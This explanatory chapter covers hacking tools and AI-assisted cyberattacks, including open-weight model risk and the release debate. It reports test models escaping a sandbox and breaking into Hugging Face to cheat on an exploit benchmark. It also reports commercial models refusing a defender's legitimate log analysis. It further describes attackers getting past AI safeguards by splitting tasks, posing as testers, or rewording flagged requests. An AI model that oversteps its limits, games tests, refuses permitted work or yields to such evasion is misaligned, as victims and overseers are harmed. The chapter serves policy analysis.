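Cobalt Strike was unusually easy to act against because its owner objected to criminal use, criminals were breaking its licence, providers could shut down the servers running it, and defenders could recognise old versions. Few other tools in this history met all four conditions.

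| Tool | Vendor that can refuse buyers | Licence that criminals break | Server to seize | Fixed files to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked Cobalt Strike | Only for new versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliver | No | No | Yes | Partly, since users can alter the source code |
| Mimikatz | No | No | None needed | Partly, for the same reason |
| Leaked LockBit builder | No | None anyone would enforce | None needed to encrypt files | Mostly, since users can change only the settings |

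Vetting works only until the first copy leaks, and one careless trial release was enough to defeat it. Taking down servers worked only while the police and companies kept doing it, and only where hosting companies responded. Sliver is free to use, so its publisher cannot sue criminals for piracy. The move from Cobalt Strike to Sliver therefore weakens both the results of the 2023 action and its legal basis. The police can still seize a Sliver server, but they have to show what its user did with it.

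## Language models and public attack tools in use, 2025–2026

Tools like Sliver and Mimikatz need an operator to read their output and decide what to do next. Since 2025 attackers have given part of that job to language models, which can run a tool, read the results and choose the next step. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see what attackers asked its models to do. Those attackers mostly used familiar methods, often with tools other people had published, and the models saved them a lot of work.

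### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered intruders using its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and banned the group's accounts as it found them over the next ten days. The intruders got into a handful of the targets, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

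The group had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run commands as well as write them. The framework split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also claimed to work for security companies testing clients' defences. Real testers make the same requests, so Claude could hardly have spotted the lie from a single job. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the group because the activity went on for so long.

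People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and writing and testing an exploit, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to extract and sort a database, and a person needed 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore contributed at most about 14 percent of the time in either example, which fits Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But people made the important decisions, and the estimate seems to leave out the skilled work of building the framework.

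Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down.

The group wrote little malware of its own. It relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source testing tools, including network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Its own programming was mainly to connect Claude to these tools. Like most state-backed groups, it could probably have operated without published tools. Their publication may have helped Claude more than it helped the group, because a model trained on public text has probably learned to use them from manuals, examples and years of forum answers. The operators would have had to give Claude instructions for a private tool, and nobody tested how well Claude would have performed using one.

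Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic described the group behind it as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The company also published no technical traces that outside investigators could use to check its account.

### Agent frameworks published for testers

The espionage group wrote its own framework, but anyone can now download one. The public frameworks are intended for security testers. They connect a language model to a collection of attack tools, record what the model finds and guide it from one stage of an attack to the next.

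HexStrike AI appeared in 2025. Check Point, an Israeli security company, described it as directing more than 150 specialised AI agents, while SC Media reported a little over a dozen. The larger number probably counts the tools the agents can use. Within hours of its release, criminals on underground forums were discussing how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix network equipment. Some claimed that it cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from days to under ten minutes. Check Point Research was more cautious, writing that attackers had "quickly tried to repurpose" the tool. Forum posts are good evidence of interest but poor evidence of successful break-ins, since the posters may be boasting or selling something.

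Villager is a tool from Cyberspike, a Chinese group that presented it as a product for security testing. A user uploaded it in late July 2025 to PyPI, the main site for sharing Python programs. It combines the tools in Kali Linux, a free collection for penetration testers, with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) counted about 10,000 downloads in two months and thought the tool could spread from testers to criminals, as Cobalt Strike had. The Hacker News (2025) reported nearly 11,000 downloads.

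Straiker, the security company that employs Regalado and Rousseau, also said that attackers were already using Villager under the guise of testing, according to ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor*. ITPro's headline attributes all the downloads to hackers, but many may have come from testers or curious people, as with Firesheep.

A third framework, CyberStrikeAI, appeared on GitHub in late 2025 and combines more than 100 existing tools. Zafar (2026), in *Open-source AI is accelerating the weaponization cycle*, reports that researchers saw it running at 21 internet addresses during five weeks of January and February 2026, and saw people use it against firewalls and remote-access equipment. Some of those addresses may have belonged to testers, but even if none did, 21 is far fewer than the thousands of Cobalt Strike servers that Bridewell finds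 in a year.

Zafar, who works for a company that sells attack testing, argued that criminals now adopt published tools faster than before. The frameworks do not establish this, since twenty years earlier attackers were already trying new Metasploit modules within a day or two of release.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has stronger evidence that attackers use public frameworks, because the company could see activity on its customers' accounts. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and several of the attackers used frameworks such as PentAGI or programs derived from them. One Russian-speaking group, which had previously stolen data from hotel-booking and financial platforms, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, using much the same method each time.

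Another user, a French-speaking activist working alone, targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. For a month he used Claude through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. He hacked at least 14 of the 42 organisations he tracked. He used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, that worked on at least four sites. He also used tens of millions of rows of stolen data to build a dark web search service where anyone could look up people affiliated with the movement he opposed.

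PentAGI saved such people from having to build the kind of framework that the espionage group had written for itself. But the activist also used Claude to build tools, including a framework for managing several agents. A published framework may save days of work for someone who already has a model this good at programming, and the saving should shrink as models improve. The model probably contributed more to the harm than the framework did.

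### How much was new

The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 collection began in ordinary ways, with stolen passwords, phishing emails and unpatched equipment. With AI, a single operator could work on dozens of victims at once, and some thefts took two or three hours from first access. People still picked most targets and decided how to make money from the results. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so greater AI autonomy did not necessarily mean greater damage.

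Anthropic also saw AI do work that had required specialists. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, including two undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for flaws in the software of security appliances. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month that were previously unknown.

A Russian espionage operation used AI agents to evade detection. When security software recognised one of its programs, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until the software no longer recognised it. Detection rules like FireEye's are much less useful if attackers can make new versions with almost no effort. Defenders can still look for what a program does on a machine, which is harder to disguise.

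Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what ordinary misuse looks like. The 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity are a broader sample. Anthropic found that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones less in technical skill than in how well they organised AI to carry out an operation. About 67 percent of the accounts, or roughly 560, had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure counts attempts, and Anthropic's data do not show how many of the programs worked or whether the users could have found equivalents free on GitHub.

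Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* concluded more cautiously that AI-enabled attacks had become more visible but mostly added to established methods. Nearly all the activity was in the lowest three levels of the company's scale for AI in malware (experimentation, adoption and optimisation). PromptSpy, for example, is Android malware that sends Google's Gemini model a description of the phone's screen and gets back instructions that help it stay installed. Another program, CANFAIL, used code written by a language model as a decoy to confuse analysts.

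Most of the attackers Recorded Future described were using older tools in older ways. In one campaign, intruders used the same six tools, including Cobalt Strike, after exploiting any of 13 flaws dating from 2016 to 2025. A ransomware group called Storm-1175 similarly used Mimikatz and several administration programs after exploiting any of ten flaws.

The two companies disagree partly because they see different evidence. If an attacker has a commercial model run ordinary tools, the victim's machines hold only traces of the tools, so an investigator may never learn that a model was involved. Recorded Future's scale would miss such attacks. Anthropic sees them, but only on its own service, and it reports the striking ones. AI probably assists far more attacks than the malware suggests, but with much less autonomy than in Anthropic's main cases.

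### How far open-weight models trail

All the attackers in Anthropic's reports used models whose use Anthropic could monitor and cut off. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared such closed models with open-weight ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed models that had performed about as well.

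The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or taking a compiled program apart. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task.

The second test used simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed.

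| Open-weight model | Closest match on the 70 tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, four months older | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

AISI concluded from GLM-5.2's results that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI put less weight on the results from simulated networks, which came from fewer tests, and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that did well there might be caught quickly in a real company. However, AISI made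 no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

Open models took four to seven months to match the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the gap held, an open model would match them between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

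The open models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, and AISI asked again until it complied. The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. That difference would matter to an attacker who tries thousands of targets and expects most attempts to fail.

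### Whether attackers use open-weight models

None of the attacks described here has been reliably traced to an open-weight model. Villager comes closest, because it was built to use DeepSeek's models, whose weights are public. But DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so someone running Villager may not have the model on their own computer. According to a headline on the website where Regalado and Rousseau published, a group called CyberCartel attacked Latin American banks with Grok, Kimi and Claude models. The same uncertainty applies there, because Kimi's developer both publishes weights and runs a service. The security company Sysdig said in July 2026 that it had found the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, which it named Jadepuffer, but *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) does not identify the model behind it.

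Attacks that use a model running on the attacker's own machine would be underreported even if they were common. Anthropic could describe its cases in detail because the attackers' requests passed through its computers. With these attacks, the model's developer receives no requests, and the victim sees only the resulting commands.

Attackers may also have had little need for open models. The espionage group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be testers, and the French activist used stolen keys, so both used a stronger model than any they could have downloaded at the time. Open models should become more attractive as they improve and as companies get better at spotting misuse.

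### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

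The company's investigators then wanted language models to read a log of more than 17,000 events, work out their order and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried commercial models, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own computers, and by its estimate finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Using this model also kept the team from sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

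GLM-5.2 made the investigation faster. Hugging Face had already detected the attack without it, and investigators reconstructed intrusions from logs long before language models existed. But hours matter while an intruder may still have access, and the company had no time to negotiate an exemption with a supplier. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to test it before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A small company may not have the computers to run a model as large as GLM-5.2, or staff who could interpret its output.

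Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a reason to publicise a case where one succeeded. The company still said in its written account that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, went further in the interview with Forlini and argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, who ignore safeguards.

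Hugging Face at first did not know which model had attacked it, and supposed it was either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during a test. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse so that it could measure their full hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises built from real software flaws. The models escaped from the test environment and went looking for the answers to the exercises. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released that month, and OpenAI described the other as an internal prototype. Keeping the models' weights private did not prevent this attack, which came from the developer's own testing.

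### Restricted releases

Some developers have kept their most capable models from most customers. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, began with about 50 organisations, according to *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability* by fdaudens. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, recalled that Anthropic was worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits as well as its skill at finding them. He thought that Fable, a related model with wider access, was more likely to refuse to write exploits.

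ExploitGym roughly measures how well models can write exploits. Each of its 898 exercises gives the model a flawed program and information about the flaw, and the model has to write a working exploit. With the models' safeguards off and several standard software protections disabled, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 exercises and GPT-5.5 on 120 within the two-hour limit. Turning the software protections back on stopped most, but not all, of the successful attacks.

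The selected defenders used their access heavily. Recorded Future reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in version 150 of its Firefox browser, compared with 22 after earlier testing with Claude Opus 4.6. The later test may also have been more thorough, which could explain part of the difference. Recorded Future also reported that the number of flaws added to the main American database in June was 43 percent above the average of the previous six months. Someone has to deal with each new report, and organisations outside the programme had to install the resulting patches without the model's help.

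The US government also influenced who could use some models. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, and the company suspended both for all users until the government lifted the controls later that month. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and released it more widely in July.

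Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its Mythos models, though it had found a lot on its weaker ones. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies had tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. These are the company's own findings over a short period, and they do not separate the effects of limited access and the models' safeguards.

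Anthropic is still in a better position than Cobalt Strike's vendor was, because its customers never receive a copy of the model that criminals could crack, and the company can cancel stolen access keys.

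## From released tools to released model weights, 2020–2026

A developer that publishes its model's weights permanently gives up the kind of control that Anthropic keeps over Claude. Since 2020, writers on AI have used the history of hacking tools to judge how much this loss matters, and have reached opposite conclusions.

### How the comparison entered the AI debate

In the debate over releasing models, people first cited the history of computer security to defend publishing. After OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and released it to show that attackers could easily do the same. One of them pointed out that researchers who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Researchers at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that writes fake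 news articles, partly on the grounds that secrecy gives no real security.

Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments work for software because software makers can patch it. They described criminals who stole money from a company by imitating its chief executive's voice over the phone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, which no update can change. Detection might not solve the problem either. When Grover's creators removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They considered only effects on security, not scientific or economic benefits.

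This part of the 2020 argument was about models that mostly produced text and speech. Models can now break into computers, and the victims of those attacks can often install a patch, so it applies better to fraud than to hacking. But a model that finds flaws can find more of them than owners have time to fix.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, went further and recommended that developers not publish the weights of some future models, at least at first. They argued that people have a reason to install software updates, which usually make a program work better for them, but that a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so users who want that ability will keep the old version. They suggested that developers instead release models in stages, let vetted researchers download them, and pay members of the public who report dangerous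 behaviour.

Project Glasswing resembles the staged release proposed in the 2023 paper, though its purpose is to give defenders a head start. The larger change since 2023 is that Chinese developers now publish weights only months behind the best closed models, so one company gains less time by withholding its own. Seger, who has since moved to the Tony Blair Institute, said in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models was that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review. The 2023 paper also treated wider control over AI as a benefit, but looked for ways to get it without releasing the most capable models.

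Kapoor and colleagues tried to make the dispute easier to settle by asking what an open model adds to existing risks. They checked seven studies of misuse against the six steps of their method and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. Using the same method, Kapoor and colleagues did find a considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone could tune an open image model to a particular person and run it on a laptop or a phone, and nobody had a good defence.

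In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Attackers have since done this with closed models, as the group in Changsha did with Claude. Most of the criminal activity that investigators have documented still involves closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate partly on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That assumption has weakened, because when Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the closed models it tried first refused much of the work.

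In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which drew on 332 public comments, the US agency NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. NTIA expected open weights to help attackers most with phishing and other deception in the near term. It doubted that hackers would bother to learn new methods, and noted that attack tools had been getting easier to obtain for years without AI. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and measure how long open models take to match closed ones, but acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a model was public.

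In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had required the report. AISI has since measured the delay for hacking ability at four to seven months. NTIA seems to have been wrong to doubt that hackers would be willing to learn, at least in the case of the closed-model users Anthropic caught.

### Three positions in 2026

Supporters of open weights argue that they equip defenders, as Metasploit did. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but said that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

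Saxe (2026), a security researcher, gave reasons in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* to expect defenders to come out ahead. He argued that defenders have far more people and computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Skilled teams can already get into any organisation they choose, so AI adds less to what they can do. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong motive to adopt new tools quickly. He also observed that models had been able to help with deceptive messages for several years without transforming attackers' operations. He accepted that attackers can remove the safety training from open weights and then train them further for attacks.

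His argument about skilled teams leaves out less skilled people, who gain most from a release. It also depends on defenders acting quickly, and their record on that is poor. In Kenna's data, patching was no faster when exploit code appeared early, and many organisations have no security staff to run a model.

Opponents of releasing weights say they are worse than tools because nobody can patch or seize them. An attacker who runs a model on his own computer may break no licence and need no outside server for it, so the methods used against cracked Cobalt Strike would be of little use. De Gregorio, in *The Open-Weight Dilemma*, a 2026 talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, said that monitoring and limits on use disappear once a developer publishes the weights. He still opposed strict rules for developers, and wanted the law to hold responsible whoever modifies or deploys a model. That could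 work against companies, but it would do little about criminals the police can't find.

According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in late September 2026 that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

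Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on cyber security policy, argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it no longer matters much whether American companies hold their models back. He cited an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, an open Chinese model released in January 2026, with closed models one to two months older. Kimi did about as well on structured hacking tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren advised governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to put their effort into securing systems. He called keeping such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle".

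He is probably right about the long run, but a delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it. Mozilla used its access to Mythos Preview to repair flaws in Firefox when AISI knew of no open model that could match it. But defenders may not be able to keep up. In late October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws at once, including one in GitLab, a program for managing code, that people called the episode "Black October". In response, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, although he thought reports of overstretched incident responders looked like "the system working". The number of disclosures does not show whether open or closed models found the flaws, or whether attackers would have found them.

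### Where the comparison with tools holds

Nobody can recall a tool or a set of weights once people have copies. Criminals kept using Utku Sen's ransomware code after he took it down. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in early 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online, as Seger and colleagues recounted. Vetting had failed in much the same way with Cobalt Strike.

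Tools and model weights age differently. EternalBlue became less useful as computers received Microsoft's patch. A model's ability to examine a program or write a convincing email does not depend on any single flaw, so an old model keeps it. Attackers will stop using that model mainly because a better one is available.

Unlike Cobalt Strike, a model puts no file on the victim's machine for a detection rule to recognise. If the model runs Mimikatz, though, the existing rules for Mimikatz still apply. With open weights, the model's developer also can't see the attacker's requests.

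That loss may be smaller than it seems. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that a request to find a flaw looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or a tester. Uren described a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while claiming the owners had authorised his work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and continued.

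**Skill.** This hacker's case also shows how much less skill a person needs with a model than with earlier tools. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files and found that he often typed only vague instructions. Claude looked up the exposed services, identified likely flaws, wrote the exploits and collected the data. In 2011 a beginner who could not get the free Zeus code to work had to ask strangers on a forum for help, whereas a model can diagnose the problem itself. Models therefore extend the "Goldilocks zone" to less skilled people than Metasploit or a ransomware builder did.

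However, the hacker used closed models. Uren thought Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on the user's own computer, would now do equally well, but he cited no test. AISI found that open models were further behind closed ones on long attacks than on short tasks. Installing and running a large model also takes some skill, unless the attacker rents access to one that someone else hosts.

**Breadth of use.** EternalBlue and Mirai were each built for one kind of attack, but an open model can help with many kinds of attack, with fraud, or with ordinary work. The financial company Revolut moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models and cut its coding costs by 90 percent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Comparing weights with Metasploit therefore understates both the possible harm and the benefits. Metasploit mostly benefited people who secure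 computers, but most people who gain from an open model do not work in security, so a judgement based only on attacks and defences leaves them out.

Mirai cost its users almost nothing to run because it used its victims' cameras, whereas an AI model needs computing power for every step. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the hardware to run the largest Llama 2 model rented for about $4 an hour, and that a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. Training the same model had cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million. Releasing the weights therefore spares an attacker the training cost but not the running cost, which still limits someone who wants to attack thousands of companies, but not someone who needs only one good flaw.

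A criminal turned Hidden Tear into working ransomware with one small edit, but giving it sound encryption took more knowledge. Similarly, removing a model's refusals by further training is fairly easy, and many people have posted versions of open models without them, but adding a skill the model lacks is much harder. OpenAI measured both kinds of change when it tested its own open model in 2025.

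GitHub could remove the weakness that Firesheep exposed, and Microsoft could patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Releasing a model doesn't expose a particular flaw that one company can fix. Each flaw later found with the model is in software with its own maintainer, who must write a patch and persuade users to install it. According to Cybernews, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argued that people can also repair the flaws they see in open models. A company can repair its own copy, but a criminal has no reason to.

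Publishing weights sometimes exposes a specific weakness that someone else can fix. Seger and colleagues noted that researchers used the weights of open models to construct strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests, and that the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Those companies could change their models for every customer at once. The older argument for disclosure applies in this case, because each closed model has one owner, who learns something from the attack and controls the fix.

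### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Researchers measured the effects of Metasploit, Zeus and Mirai only after their release, if at all. In 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of releasing its two gpt-oss models before it did so. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then compared it with models that people could already use.

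The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking separately.

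The hacking exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The team trained the model on 264 of them and kept a harder, professional set for the final test. They also used five simulated networks that required a sequence of steps. For comparison, they ran o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated well below "High", the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards.

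The training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 did better on every test. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original model had never refused these exercises, and web access rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach.

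The team also let the model repeat its attempts, and estimated that it would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many tries would be practical for an attacker searching a copy of a program on his own computer, but on somebody else's network so many failures would probably give him away.

The biology results were less reassuring. The altered model was generally the most capable of the open models tested, and in outside tests designed with the non-profit SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It still scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's own measures. On most tests, at least one other open model scored similarly to the unaltered model without browsing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model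 Card* (2025), and the company released the models in August 2025.

The test is a good example for other developers because it examined what the model could do after an attacker modified it, while earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version refused requests. It resembles the Budapest experiment with Duqu and Flame, but OpenAI had a better baseline because it could run the alternatives side by side.

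The team compared an enhanced gpt-oss with rival open models that it had not retrained, which makes the added risk look larger than it was. Other limits of the study make the risk look smaller. The hacking exercises contained no real undiscovered flaws, and the software around the model was simple. Later users might get more out of the same weights with better software, as people did when they built HexStrike and PentAGI around existing models, and OpenAI could not then withdraw the weights. The tests also measured the model's ability on exercises, which is weak evidence of how many people would use it to attack anyone.

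Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level even if each one added little to the baseline. This concern has become more pressing since 2025, because a new model that only matched GLM-5.2 would now pass a comparison with its rivals, although it would be much more useful to an attacker than gpt-oss was.

### An estimate with invented numbers

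Suppose a developer must decide whether to publish the weights of a finished model. The numbers here are invented. Publication would let 200 people attack companies they could not have attacked before. If the developer holds back, another will publish an equally good open model in six months. Defenders start preparing today because the developer has warned them, and after 18 months they will have adapted so well that the model no longer helps these 200 people.

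If the developer publishes now, the 200 attackers have 18 months before the defenders are ready, or 3,600 attacker-months. If it holds back, they start six months later and have 12 months, or 2,400 attacker-months. Publishing therefore adds 1,200 attacker-months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attacker-months if published now | If held back | Added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
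| Starting case | 3,600 | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| 400 attackers newly enabled | 7,200 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Substitute appears after 12 months | 3,600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Defenders need 9 months | 1,800 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Defenders need 10 months if the model is public, 18 if not | 2,000 | 2,400 | −400 |
| Defenders start only when attackers have an open model | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |

The result rises in proportion to the number of new attackers, and also to the wait for a substitute, as long as that wait is shorter than the time defenders need. Halving the time defenders need changes the totals but not the difference between them, because defenders are quicker whether or not the developer publishes. In this example, the substitute arrives after six months, so the release prevents attacks on balance only if it helps defenders adapt more than six months sooner.

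Saxe is in effect betting that public models speed defenders up this much. Uren's position is close to the last row, where holding back only postpones the same attacks, though he wants governments to use the time to prepare. The case for delay depends on defenders starting early and continuing to work, which is the purpose of a programme like Glasswing.

The calculation also shows why developers can disagree with somebody judging the whole field. If every developer able to build such a model waited until defenders were ready, none of the 3,600 attacker-months would occur. But the first to publish can fairly say that its decision added only 1,200, and the second, publishing six months later, can say that its decision added nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have both consider the full 3,600, which is reasonable if the developers can coordinate, but Chinese and American companies have shown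 little sign of doing so.

There is evidence for some of these inputs. AISI's figure of four to seven months is a fair guide to the wait for a substitute when a leading company considers publishing its best model. For gpt-oss, the wait in hacking was close to zero because o3 and other models were already available, so by this method the release added almost nothing. Defenders need a few months to secure most of the machines in Kenna's data, but many of the devices that Mirai's descendants infect are never secured.

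The number of newly enabled attackers is the hardest to estimate. The closest historical figure is probably Kaspersky's count of 77 LockBit samples that did not carry the gang's name, but those are files, not people.
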